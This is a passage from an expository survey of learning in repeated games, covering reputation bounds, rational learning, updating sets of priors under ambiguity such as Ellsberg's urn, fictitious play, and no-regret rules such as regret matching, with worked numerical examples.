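| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns more in a single round from low effort, and a customer wants the customised product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is above one half. If everyone is sure of these payoffs and the firm is patient, its average payoff per round can be anything from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. The firm's past effort gives a customer no reason to expect high effort now, however long the record.

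Now suppose that customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed to high effort in every round. An ordinary firm could also make high effort in every round. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is at most one half, so seeing high effort then at least doubles the weight on the committed firm. As before, this can happen at most six times. In the worst case it happens in the first six rounds, when the firm gets 0, and the firm gets 2 in every round after that. Its average payoff is then 2δ⁶, which is 1.06 at δ = 0.9, 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.99 at δ = 0.999. No Nash equilibrium can give the ordinary firm less, since it could always switch to this plan. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general form of the bound, in which the number of bad rounds depends on the prior weight of the committed type and not on the discount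 factor.

Customers may never conclude that the firm is committed. If they already expect an ordinary firm to make high effort, they learn nothing from seeing high effort, but they buy the customised product because they expect it.

Reputation thus removes most of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows in this game, but it does less in others. In the prisoner's dilemma against opponents who play once, a player known to be committed to cooperation would meet only defection. His best commitment is therefore to defect, which earns the payoff of 4 he could get without any reputation. If the opponent also cares about the future, the opponent may not play his best reply today because he fears what would follow. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a bound for this case that is generally lower than Fudenberg and Levine's.

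Customers learn more slowly when what they observe is noisy. Suppose they see only a review, which is good two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort. A customer who is undecided between the products then makes an error of only 0.057 in forecasting the review, so there can be 81 bad rounds on average. Under Mailath and Samuelson's formula, the firm gets at least about 1.84 per round at δ = 0.999, but at δ = 0.99 the guarantee is only 0.37, less than it would get from low effort. For a very patient firm the gain from reputation is still large, because with reviews like these and no committed type, low effort in every round is the only equilibrium outcome. But Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that under noise of this kind customers eventually work out which type they face, so the reputation does not last.

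The effect can also vanish if customers observe effort only when they buy. Suppose a customer gets 1 from buying when effort is high, −1 when it is low, and 0 from not buying. If each customer expects low effort, nobody buys, so nobody observes any effort. The firm gets 0 in this equilibrium, even if there is some chance that it is committed to high effort. The count limits how often customers can be surprised, which doesn't help the firm here because customers who don't buy see nothing that could surprise them.

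### Which equilibrium, and how soon

Kalai and Lehrer's players approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the folk theorem implies that patient players have a very wide range of equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both lean towards grim trigger will cooperate, while two who are each nearly sure that the other always defects will defect. Their beliefs can contain a grain of truth in either case. Levy points out that play need not settle on one equilibrium and can be close to different ones at different dates. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore supports the use of Nash equilibrium in repeated games but doesn't help predict which equilibrium will occur.

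Learning also does not correct players' beliefs about branches that play never reaches. The two unconditional cooperators will each go on fearing a punishment that the other would never carry out. The proof builds its equilibrium from such beliefs, so it establishes only Nash equilibrium, not subgame perfection.

Kalai and Lehrer also give no date by which play is close to equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem with a date that depends on ε and works with probability above 1 − ε, but the date also depends on the real strategies, which the players do not know. The bound on the number of surprises does not limit when they happen. If the opponent's strategy is to cooperate for 999 rounds and then defect forever, the big surprise comes in round 1,000. The player can't tell how many of his six surprises are still to come, because he does not know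 which strategy is the true one.

If the prior puts a weight of 0.01 on the opponent's true strategy, the squared gaps between the true and the forecast probability of cooperation have an expected total of at most 2.3 over the whole game. The typical gap is therefore at most about 0.15 over the first 100 rounds and 0.015 over the first 10,000. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) proves a general version of this result. Under absolute continuity, forecasts of the near future improve at the rate 1/√t, except in a negligible share of rounds.

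*A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* (Sandroni and Werlang, 1995) shows that absolute continuity does not lead to approximate Nash play in games with a known last round, even very long ones, as it does in infinite games. In an infinite game, the condition also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time, such as cooperation forever. A finite game has no such events, so the condition requires little more than that Bayes' rule never requires dividing by zero.

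Suppose a player can take a safe payoff of 1 in each of 100 rounds, or a gamble that pays 3 if his opponent cooperates and 0 if the opponent defects. He believes that the opponent tosses a fair coin every round, so he expects 1.5 from the gamble and takes it each time. The opponent always defects, and the player gets 0 in every round, though in any equilibrium he would get at least as much as the safe option pays. His belief contains a grain of truth, because it gives constant defection a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But that weight is small enough to let him put even odds on the opponent's move in all 100 rounds. If the game never ended, the weight would be zero and his belief would no longer contain a grain of truth.

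A prior protects a player in a long finite game if its weight on the truth does not shrink towards zero as the game gets longer. *Does rational learning lead to Nash equilibrium in finitely repeated games?* (Sandroni, 1998) replaces absolute continuity with asymptotic continuity, a stronger requirement that restores convergence to Nash equilibrium in finite games. The two requirements are equivalent in infinite games.

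## Sets of priors: updating when the odds are unknown

Kalai and Lehrer's result needs a prior that gives some weight to what the opponent really does, but a player who meets a stranger may have no reason to pick one prior over another. Economists call uncertainty without known odds ambiguity. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a player in this position keep a set of priors and choose the plan whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility.

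The rule can change a player's choice. Suppose, as before, that the opponent either plays grim trigger or always defects, and δ = 0.5. Cooperating first and then copying is worth 4 + 12p, and always defecting is worth 8 + 6p. A Bayesian with p = 0.7 cooperates, since 12.4 beats 12.2. A player who thinks p could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9 compares the lowest values, 10 for cooperating and 11 for defecting, and defects.

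This player has no trouble keeping to his plan, because the first move reveals which opponent he faces under every prior in his set. If his priors still disagreed after that move, he might want to abandon the plan.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and each bet below pays 1 if the ball has a winning colour.

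| Winning colours | Probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Black** | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| **Red or yellow** | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| **Black or yellow** | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The maxmin rule yields the same choices, but no single prior does, because the first choice implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow wins in both bets, so these choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many experiments and models that followed.

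Suppose the player has chosen to bet on black or yellow. Before he sees the ball, he will learn whether it is yellow, and he may then switch from black to red. If it is yellow, he wins either way. If it is not, he applies Bayes' rule to every prior. With n black balls in the urn, the probability of red is then 30/(30 + n), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the remaining probability is on black. Red's worst-case probability is 1/3 and black's is 0, so he switches and ends up with red or yellow, the bet he originally rejected.

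The mix of black and yellow balls didn't matter to his bet at first, because he won on either color. Once yellow is ruled out, having fewer black balls lowers his chance of winning.

Other ways of updating a set do no better. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2007) considers a rule that keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability. In this urn, only the prior with 60 black balls and no yellow ones remains. The player then sticks to black or yellow, but someone who had bet on red alone would switch to black.

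### Enlarging the set

Epstein and Schneider (*Recursive multiple-priors*, 2003) prove a counterpart of the theorem that ties dynamic consistency to Bayes' rule. Suppose a player uses the maxmin rule at every point and ignores branches that can no longer happen. He is then dynamically consistent exactly when his set of priors is rectangular and he updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if taking the odds of the news from one prior, and the odds after each piece of news from any prior in the set, always gives a prior in the set. With such a set, he can find the worst case one stage at a time, working backwards, and get the same answer as if he judged the whole plan at once.

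Ellsberg's set fails this test. Under one prior all 60 balls are black, so the news will certainly be "not yellow". Under another all 60 are yellow, so a ball that isn't yellow must be red. Combining the first prior's probability of the news with the second's probabilities given that news yields a prior under which the ball is certainly red, although the player knows that only a third of the balls are red.

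The smallest rectangular set that contains Ellsberg's set includes this prior and all the other combinations. The probability of red runs from 1/9 to 1, and that of black or yellow from 0 to 8/9. The set therefore no longer reflects the only thing the player knew about black and yellow, that together they make up two thirds of the urn. In the worst case, black or yellow is worth 0 and red or yellow is still worth 1/3, so he chooses red or yellow at the outset and keeps to it. His choices are consistent, but he no longer prefers black or yellow, which is the preference the theory was meant to explain.

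The loss is smaller when the player knows more. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider an urn with between 15 and 45 balls of each unknown colour. Enlarging the set of priors lowers the worst-case probability of black or yellow from 2/3 to 4/9 but leaves that of red or yellow at 1/2, so the ranking still reverses. They treat each prior as an expert with a veto, such as an epidemiologist advising a prime minister. Enlarging the set adds experts who combine one colleague's forecast of the news with another's interpretation of it.

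Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn. They reply that the set a player uses to make decisions reflects both the urns he thinks possible and his reasoning about what he will do later, so it depends on the news he expects. If he were going to learn whether the ball is red, Ellsberg's original set would already be rectangular.

Epstein and Schneider also argue that in many problems people think one step ahead from the start. Suppose a player believes only that his opponent will cooperate in each round with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and that this probability may vary from round to round in any way. His set of priors is already rectangular, so he doesn't have to change it to be dynamically consistent. But he learns nothing from play. After a hundred cooperative moves, he still puts the probability of cooperation in the next round between 0.4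 and 0.6. Epstein and Schneider do allow the range to depend on the history, which makes learning possible.

Enlarging the set of priors again causes a problem when the player is trying to learn something fixed. In the example of the friendly or hostile opponent, if the prior probability of friendly can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance that the opponent's first move is out of character (a friendly one defects or a hostile one cooperates) is exactly 0.2 under every prior. In the enlarged set, it ranges from about 0.10 to 0.37. Yan (2026) gives the general reason in *The Price of Relearning*. A fixed but unknown parameter links what will happen after different histories, but the enlarged set lets each history have its own parameter. This is a serious drawback in a repeated game, where a player hopes to learn a fixed strategy from past play.

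### Beliefs that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and allow Ellsberg's choices, but give up consequentialism, as Machina did in his example of the mother who refuses a second coin toss. Their player applies Bayes' rule to only some of his priors, and his plan determines which ones.

If he planned to bet on black or yellow, then when he hears "not yellow" he can drop every prior under which red is more likely than black. Updating the remaining priors gives black a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, so black is worth 1/2 and red 1/3, and he stays with black. If yellow had paid nothing, he would have planned to bet on red. He would then drop the priors that favour black, and red would be worth 1/2 and black 0. The news and the remaining options are the same in both cases, and his beliefs differ only because of what a yellow ball would have paid.

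Giving him even odds in both cases would avoid this if he had only two options, because he would then be willing to carry out either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding a third option. In this urn, it could pay 0.6 if the ball is red or black, and the same as the other options if it is yellow. He would not choose it beforehand in either case. But to turn it down after the news, he must give black a probability of at least 0.6 in one case and red at least 0.6 in the other.

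Their version of dynamic consistency requires only that the chosen plan remain the best one available. They prove that no rule for updating a maxmin player's set of priors to another set can always preserve his whole ranking of the available plans. Some rules can meet a slightly stronger requirement than theirs, that plans tied for best before the news stay tied afterward if they differ only within the event he has learned of.

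Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for research on AI, preserves the whole ranking. For each prior, the player keeps the probabilities of the states that are still possible, without rescaling them, and a constant equal to the expected payoff, under that prior, from the branches that the news has ruled out. He adds this constant to an option's expected payoff under the unscaled probabilities, and values the option at the lowest total across the priors.

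Let b be the probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − b. If yellow would have paid 1, the constant is 2/3 − b, and after "not yellow" the options are worth

black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

These are the values the two bets had before the news, so the player has no reason to switch. If yellow would have paid nothing, the constant is 0, and he prefers red at 1/3 to black at 0. The full rule also rescales the totals, which doesn't affect the ranking. A Bayesian can ignore the constant because with a single prior it is the same for every option. With several priors it varies from prior to prior, so it affects which prior gives the worst case.

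The theory also uses sets of distributions as hypotheses that settle some questions and leave others open. For example, a hypothesis might be that the opponent cooperates in every even-numbered round, with nothing assumed about the odd ones. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the player could never describe the opponent's full strategy, so it requires less of the player than a grain of truth does.

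Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version does not conflict with theories that use sets of priors.

### Planning around the reversal

A player can also keep all his priors, accept that he will change his mind, and plan accordingly. The economist Robert Strotz introduced this idea, called consistent planning, in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The player works out what he will do after each piece of news, then chooses the best plan among those he will carry out.

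In the urn example, he knows he will switch to red if he learns that the ball is not yellow. A bet on black or yellow with the right to switch is therefore a bet on red or yellow, which is worth 1/3 to him. Without that right, the bet is worth 2/3. He would pay up to 1/3 to give up the right to switch, or to stop anyone from telling him before the payout whether the ball is yellow.

Theorists usually describe consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) instead derives it from assumptions about how one person ranks decision trees, without requiring us to take the selves literally. This approach also accommodates laboratory behavior. *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games* (Ellis, 2018) reports that more subjects satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

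Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, give a reason to accept the reversal. Their player has two rankings. The objective one puts one option above another only if every prior agrees. When the priors disagree and he must choose, he uses the second, which compares options by their worst case. The objective ranking is dynamically consistent when he updates each prior by Bayes' rule. In the urn, the priors disagree about black and red both before and after the news, so the evidence never favours either colour, and only his worst-case choice reverses.

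### Starting afresh each period

All these players update the set they began with. A company that re-estimates demand every month instead builds a new set around its latest estimate. Yan gives an example that fits the friendly or hostile opponent. The player starts with an estimate of 0.5 that the opponent is friendly and a range from 0.3 to 0.7. After a cooperative move, his estimate rises to 0.8. If he updates every prior, the range becomes 0.632 to 0.903, whereas he might choose 0.7 to 0.9 if he rebuilds the set.

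The player can now take a safe 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 if the opponent is friendly and loses 1 if the opponent is hostile. In the worst case, the bet is worth 0.263 under the updated set and 0.4 under the rebuilt one. He planned to take the safe payoff, but with the rebuilt set he takes the bet. Judged by his original set, betting after cooperation and playing safe after defection is worth 0.286 in the worst case, against 0.3 for always playing safe. Yan calls this kind of loss the Price of Relearning. The player has applied Bayes' rule correctly to his estimate, but he has changed the standard he uses to judge his plan.

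Rebuilding is appealing because it lets the player narrow the set as data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds under every prior by the same factor, so the highest odds in the updated set stay 49/9, or about 5.4, times the lowest. In the rebuilt set they are only about 3.9 times the lowest. Yan proves that if evidence can be arbitrarily weak and point in any direction, no method of rebuilding can both match updating and shrink a set of more than one prior to a single belief short of certainty.

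Updating can still remove the ambiguity as the player approaches certainty. Once he has seen five more cooperative moves than defections, even his most pessimistic prior, once updated, gives a probability of 0.998 that the opponent is friendly. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes earlier models in which a person who keeps drawing from the same urn eventually learns the truth, and presents one in which the ambiguity can last. It can also last in Epstein and Schneider's model when the game never ends, because the priors in a rectangular set, unlike Blackwell and Dubins's, need not agree in the long run.

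### Games between ambiguity-averse players

In a game, different players learn different things, and a set of priors that is rectangular for one player's news may not be for another's. Ellis studies games in which each player has a type, such as a firm's cost, and learns his own type but not the others'. He assumes that every combination of types is possible, and that

- each player is dynamically consistent about the news he himself will receive,
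- each player satisfies consequentialism, and
- before anyone learns his type, all players evaluate uncertainty in the same way, though their tastes may differ.

The last condition extends the usual assumption of a common prior. Ellis proves that the players must then treat uncertainty about types as expected-utility maximisers would.

Suppose there are two firms, each with high or low costs. The first firm will learn its own cost, so its ranking of plans that differ only when its cost is low can't depend on what those plans pay when its cost is high. Both firms evaluate uncertainty in the same way, so the same must hold for the second firm's cost. The event that the first firm's cost is low overlaps with the event that the second's is low, and Ellis uses a theorem of W. M. Gorman to show that the value of any plan must then be a sum with a separate term for each combination of costs. Such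 a sum rules out Ellsberg's choices. For maxmin players, the set of priors shrinks to a single prior over the firms' costs. They can still be ambiguity-averse about things the firms' costs don't determine, such as the state of demand.

No two of the three conditions are enough to produce this result. Ellis finds that nearly all work on auctions and contracts with ambiguity-averse participants violates one of them. This can matter in practice, because a bidder who is glad to take part once he knows his valuation might have refused before learning it.

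In Ellis's model, types are drawn by chance, so a player learns nothing from his own type about how the others play. In a repeated game a player also learns from moves, which makes consequentialism look less natural. For example, a player who uses forward induction draws conclusions from the options his opponent passed up, so he takes into account branches that can no longer be reached.

A basic result about random strategies can also fail under ambiguity. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything he has seen and done can achieve the same effect by picking a complete plan at random in advance or by randomising at each move. For an expected-utility maximiser, it follows that a random plan is best in advance exactly when it is best at every move he expects to reach.

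Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, show that this second step fails for maxmin players. In their example the first player chooses L, R or O. If he chooses O, the game ends and the second player gets −1. Otherwise the second player chooses M or N without knowing which of L and R the first player chose, and gets the following:

| | First player chose L | First player chose R |
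|---|---|---|
| **M** | 0 | 101 |
| **N** | 101 | 100 |

Suppose the second player gives R a probability of at least 0.98 and has no idea how the other 0.02 is divided. When he plans in advance, his worst case is that it all goes to O, where his choice makes no difference. M is then worth 98.96 and N 97.98, so he plans M. When his turn comes, he knows that the first player did not choose O, so the worst case for M is now that the whole 0.02 goes to L. M is worth 98.98 and N is worth 100. He now does best by playing M with probability 1/102 and N otherwise, which gives him about 100.01 whether the first player chose L or R. His best choice has changed even though each player moves only once, which makes randomising in advance equivalent to randomising at the move.

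Enlarging the second player's set until it is rectangular removes the difference, and he then plans from the start to play M with probability 1/102. But Aryal and Stauber add a third player who knows only part of what the others did. If the third player shares the second player's beliefs about the first, and treats the moves of the other two as independent, a set that is rectangular for the second player generates one that is not rectangular for the third, so for some payoffs the third player will abandon his plan. Aryal and Stauber conclude that an analyst must let the players' beliefs differ, consider only certain games, or assume that the players anticipate their own changes of plan and allow for them.

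Pahlke (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, lets players' beliefs differ. All players receive the same imprecise information about types, and each builds his own rectangular set of priors from it, according to what he might observe during the game. Pahlke defines a version of sequential equilibrium for this setting and proves that one exists under her conditions. Ambiguity can also create equilibria that would be impossible without it. The results of Ellis and of Aryal and Stauber do not apply because the players no longer share a set of priors. But two players with the same information now hold different priors only because they expect to observe different things, and, as in the urn example, some of those priors may contradict that information.

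Eran Hanany, Peter Klibanoff and Sujoy Mukerji let beliefs depend on plans, which allows them to prove that sequential equilibria exist. Their players follow the smooth ambiguity model, so they assign probabilities to the priors themselves and give extra weight to the bad ones rather than considering only the worst. Changing the model doesn't remove the conflict between dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that a player who follows this model and keeps both must also satisfy a condition much like rectangularity.

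### Are Ellsberg's choices rational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object to the whole programme, arguing that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as attention to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. Both occur in the urn example. The player whose beliefs depend on his plan prefers black to red only because of a payoff on yellow that he can no longer receive. The player who plans around his reversal will pay to avoid learning something about the ball. A player with a rectangular set of priors avoids both problems, but he doesn't make Ellsberg's choices.

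They also deny that the sets in these models are beliefs in the sense economists and game theorists need, since there is no satisfactory way to update them. They see Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit applied in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them in his own favour, and people carry this suspicion into a laboratory where nobody has rigged the odds. If they are right, the suspicion may be less of a mistake in a repeated game, where the opponent often gains from the player's errors.

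Siniscalchi answers the charge about information by arguing that refusing it reflects a trade-off. Information lets a person adapt but makes it harder for him to commit to a plan, and someone who knows how he will react may reasonably prefer the commitment. Other defenders reply that people may still want to choose this way after reflection, and that the models help to explain economic behaviour whether or not it is rational. Siniscalchi's reply is persuasive for a player who can foresee his own reversal, but it gives him no reason to trust the worst case after the news more than the one before it.

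In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley, who proposed the rule that every prior must agree, exposed a weakness in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. A set of priors only partly fills that gap, because the player still has to decide which priors to include.

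## Learning rules that need no prior: fictitious play and regret

A player who has no good reason to pick a prior, or a set of priors, can instead look for a learning rule that does well whatever the opponent does. The player judges the rule by what it guarantees over many rounds, and the rule need not rest on a coherent belief about strategies. The oldest such rule, fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, does rest on a belief.

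### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next move, and makes the move with the highest expected payoff. A player may start with counts above zero, as if he had already observed some moves. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, interprets these starting counts as a prior belief about the opponent, and their total as the player's confidence in that belief.

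That interpretation is exact. Suppose a player thinks that his opponent cooperates with a fixed but unknown probability θ in every round, and that his prior density for θ is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. After c cooperative moves and d defections, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by θᶜ(1 − θ)ᵈ. The density keeps its form, with a + c in place of a and b + d in place of b, and the probability of cooperation in the next round is

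(a + c)/(a + b + c + d).

This is the frequency that a fictitious player calculates from starting counts of a and b. With a = b = 1, every θ is equally likely at first. After three cooperative moves and one defection, the player expects cooperation with probability 4/6.

A player with this belief thinks his moves affect neither what the opponent does later nor what he himself will learn. So the best reply to the current counts is also the best plan for the repeated game at any δ, and he is dynamically consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma his plan is to defect forever.

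The belief is false if the opponent is learning too. Suppose two people meet every day in a narrow corridor, and each gets 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they collide. Each starts with a count of 1 for the other choosing left and 1.5 for right, so both go left. The counts are now 2 and 1.5, so the next day both go right. The counts become 2 and 2.5, both go left again, and they collide every day. Over time, each person goes left about half the time. If they chose independently with those frequencies, they would be in a Nash equilibrium and each would average 0.5 a day. Instead they get 0, because their moves are perfectly correlated and neither keeps track of the correlation.

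### Where the frequencies converge

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies in fictitious play approach the set of Nash equilibria from any starting counts, however the players break ties. Others later proved convergence for most games in which one player has two moves, and for potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing their own move. In *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (Heymann and Mertikopoulos, 2026), fictitious play also came close to equilibrium in sealed-bid auctions with correlated bidder values, a case no theorem covers.

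In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play does not converge. It amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0. Suppose one player is choosing rock and the other scissors. After seeing enough rock, the loser switches to paper. The first player now loses, and after seeing enough paper he switches to scissors. The other then moves to rock, and play continues to cycle through all six outcomes that have a winner.

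Each switch takes longer than the one before, because the new moves have to outweigh a longer record. In the long run, each spell lasts about 1.47 times as long as the last one, so a full cycle takes nearly ten times as long as the previous cycle and the frequencies never settle. Because the players avoid ties, each one's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, which is more than the 1/3 each would get in the only Nash equilibrium.

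Even in zero-sum games, convergence can be very slow. One measure of convergence is the gap, the total the two players would gain if each switched to his best reply to the other's frequencies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that halving it would take about four times as many rounds. Robinson's proof gives a much weaker guarantee, under which halving the gap in a game where each player has ten moves could take 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds.

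Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted the conjecture in 2014 for players who break ties in the least helpful way. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refuted it without relying on ties, using a ten-move game in which halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then showed that no single polynomial rate holds for all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks only as fast as 1 over the k-th root of t. With 76 moves (k = 8), halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

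The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where the players repeat rock, then paper, then scissors, in runs that get longer with each pass. Pass q lasts 9q + 18 rounds and raises the highest total score of any move by 1. After q passes, about 4.5q² rounds have been played and the highest score is about q. The gap is proportional to the highest score per round, so both fall like 1/√t. Abernethy and colleagues then build a larger game around this one, with extra moves that reset the relative scores. The players therefore go through long stretches of the smaller game repeatedly, at ever higher scores. In the k-th game, pass q lasts about qᵏ⁻¹ rounds and the highest score is also about qᵏ⁻¹. About qᵏ rounds have been played by then, so the score per round is about 1/q.

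Moon shows that frequencies can approach the set of equilibria without ever settling on one of them. In one of his examples, player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses up** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Player 1 chooses down** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium player 2 always chooses C, and player 1 may choose up with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While player 1's frequency of up is in that range, player 2 chooses C, which adds equally to the scores of player 1's two moves. The move with the higher score keeps its lead, so player 1 repeats it until his frequency leaves the range. Player 2 then punishes him, the other move takes the lead, and his frequency moves back across the range.

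Whether fictitious play converges also depends on how players value uncertain payoffs. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, study players who, for instance, judge a move by its average payoff in the worst tenth of cases. When each player has two moves, play still converges as long as each player's preference between them reverses only finitely often as the opponent's odds vary. When one player has two moves and the other has three, they give an example in which play between a cautious player and an expected-utility maximizer never converges, at least when both adjust continuously. Play between two expected-utility maximizers does converge in such games, so the failure is due to the caution.

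### Regret

The two people in the corridor have an obvious complaint. If either had stayed on the left throughout, he would have avoided half of the collisions. Regret measures this complaint. After n rounds, a player's regret per round is

(1/n) × (the most that any single move would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made − what the player earned).

In the corridor, average regret stays at 1/2. A rule has no regret if its average regret approaches zero, or falls below it, for every possible sequence of moves by the opponent. James Hannan showed in 1957 that such rules exist. They need no grain of truth, since the guarantee holds whatever strategy the opponent uses.

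No deterministic rule can have this property, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. An opponent who can predict the player's move can make that move earn 0 and every other move earn 1. The player then earns nothing, while some fixed move would have earned an average of at least 1/2 per round. Fictitious play is deterministic, apart from how it breaks ties.

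A little randomness fixes this. With exponential weights, a player multiplies each move's weight by a constant slightly above 1 for each unit the move would have earned, and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. If payoffs lie between 0 and h and there are k moves, a suitable constant keeps the player's expected regret per round over n rounds below 2h√(ln k / n). Another method, which amounts to fictitious play with some noise, adds a random imaginary payoff to each move's total and picks the move with the highest result. Its guarantee is nearly as good.

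Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a simpler rule in 2000, called regret matching. In the basic version, the player keeps a running total for each move of how much more it would have earned than he did. He then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to the positive totals, or at random if none is positive, as *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes. Here are four rounds of Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, with rock, paper and scissors always in that order:

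| Round | Player's odds | Player's move | Opponent's move | Payoff | Regret totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | paper | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 0, 1 | scissors | rock | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | paper | scissors | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **4** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | scissors | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

In round 5 he plays rock for certain.

The way the rule sets the odds keeps his regret small. Before round 4, for example, his totals are 1, 1 and 1, and against scissors he expects to earn 1/3, so the totals change on average by +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. If we multiply each average change by the total it adds to, counting negative totals as zero, the products sum to zero. This happens in every round against every opponent. The sum of the squares of the positive totals therefore grows on average by no more than the sum of the squared changes, which is at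 most 2 a round here because only the totals for the two moves he didn't make can change. After t rounds his largest total is on average at most √(2t), and his regret per round at most √(2/t), or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds.

### What average play approaches

A player's regret is what he would have gained by playing one fixed move throughout while the others' moves stayed as recorded. If no player could have gained this way, the frequencies with which each combination of moves occurred form a coarse correlated equilibrium. So when all players follow no-regret rules, these frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria almost by definition.

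A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, must pass a stricter test. The test uses a hypothetical mediator who draws a combination of moves according to the frequencies and privately tells each player his own part. The frequencies form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what his instruction reveals about the others' moves. In Shapley's game, the mediator might draw each of the six outcomes that have a winner with probability 1/6. A player told to choose rock then knows that the other is equally likely to have been told paper or scissors. Rock and scissors would each win half the time and paper would never win, so he cannot gain by disobeying. Each player gets 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are independent.

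The two notions can differ sharply. Suppose two people play ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the loser pays the winner 1, and every round is a tie, with each move making up a third of the ties. Any fixed move would also have broken even, so neither player has any regret and the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But both have swap regret, which measures what a player would have gained by replacing one of his moves with another every time he made it. Either player could have won every round by choosing paper whenever he chose rock, scissors whenever he chose paper, and rock whenever he chose scissors.

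If every player's swap regret vanishes, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell's main rule achieves this. After making a move, the player calculates how much he would have gained by using each alternative every time he made that move. He switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to this gain if it is positive, and repeats his move with the remaining probability. Only the record over all rounds converges, and play over shorter periods may not. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) describes two players using this rule in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Measured over windows of 200 rounds, their play strays far from equilibrium for long stretches.

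In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs cancel when their regrets are added, leaving exactly the gap defined earlier. If both regrets vanish, the players' separate frequencies of play approach a Nash equilibrium. Regret matching therefore achieves, in every zero-sum game, the 1/√t rate that Karlin wrongly expected of fictitious play. Outside zero-sum games, both rules can be slow to reach a Nash equilibrium even when they do reach one. According to *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026), both can take exponentially long in potential games.

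### What regret misses

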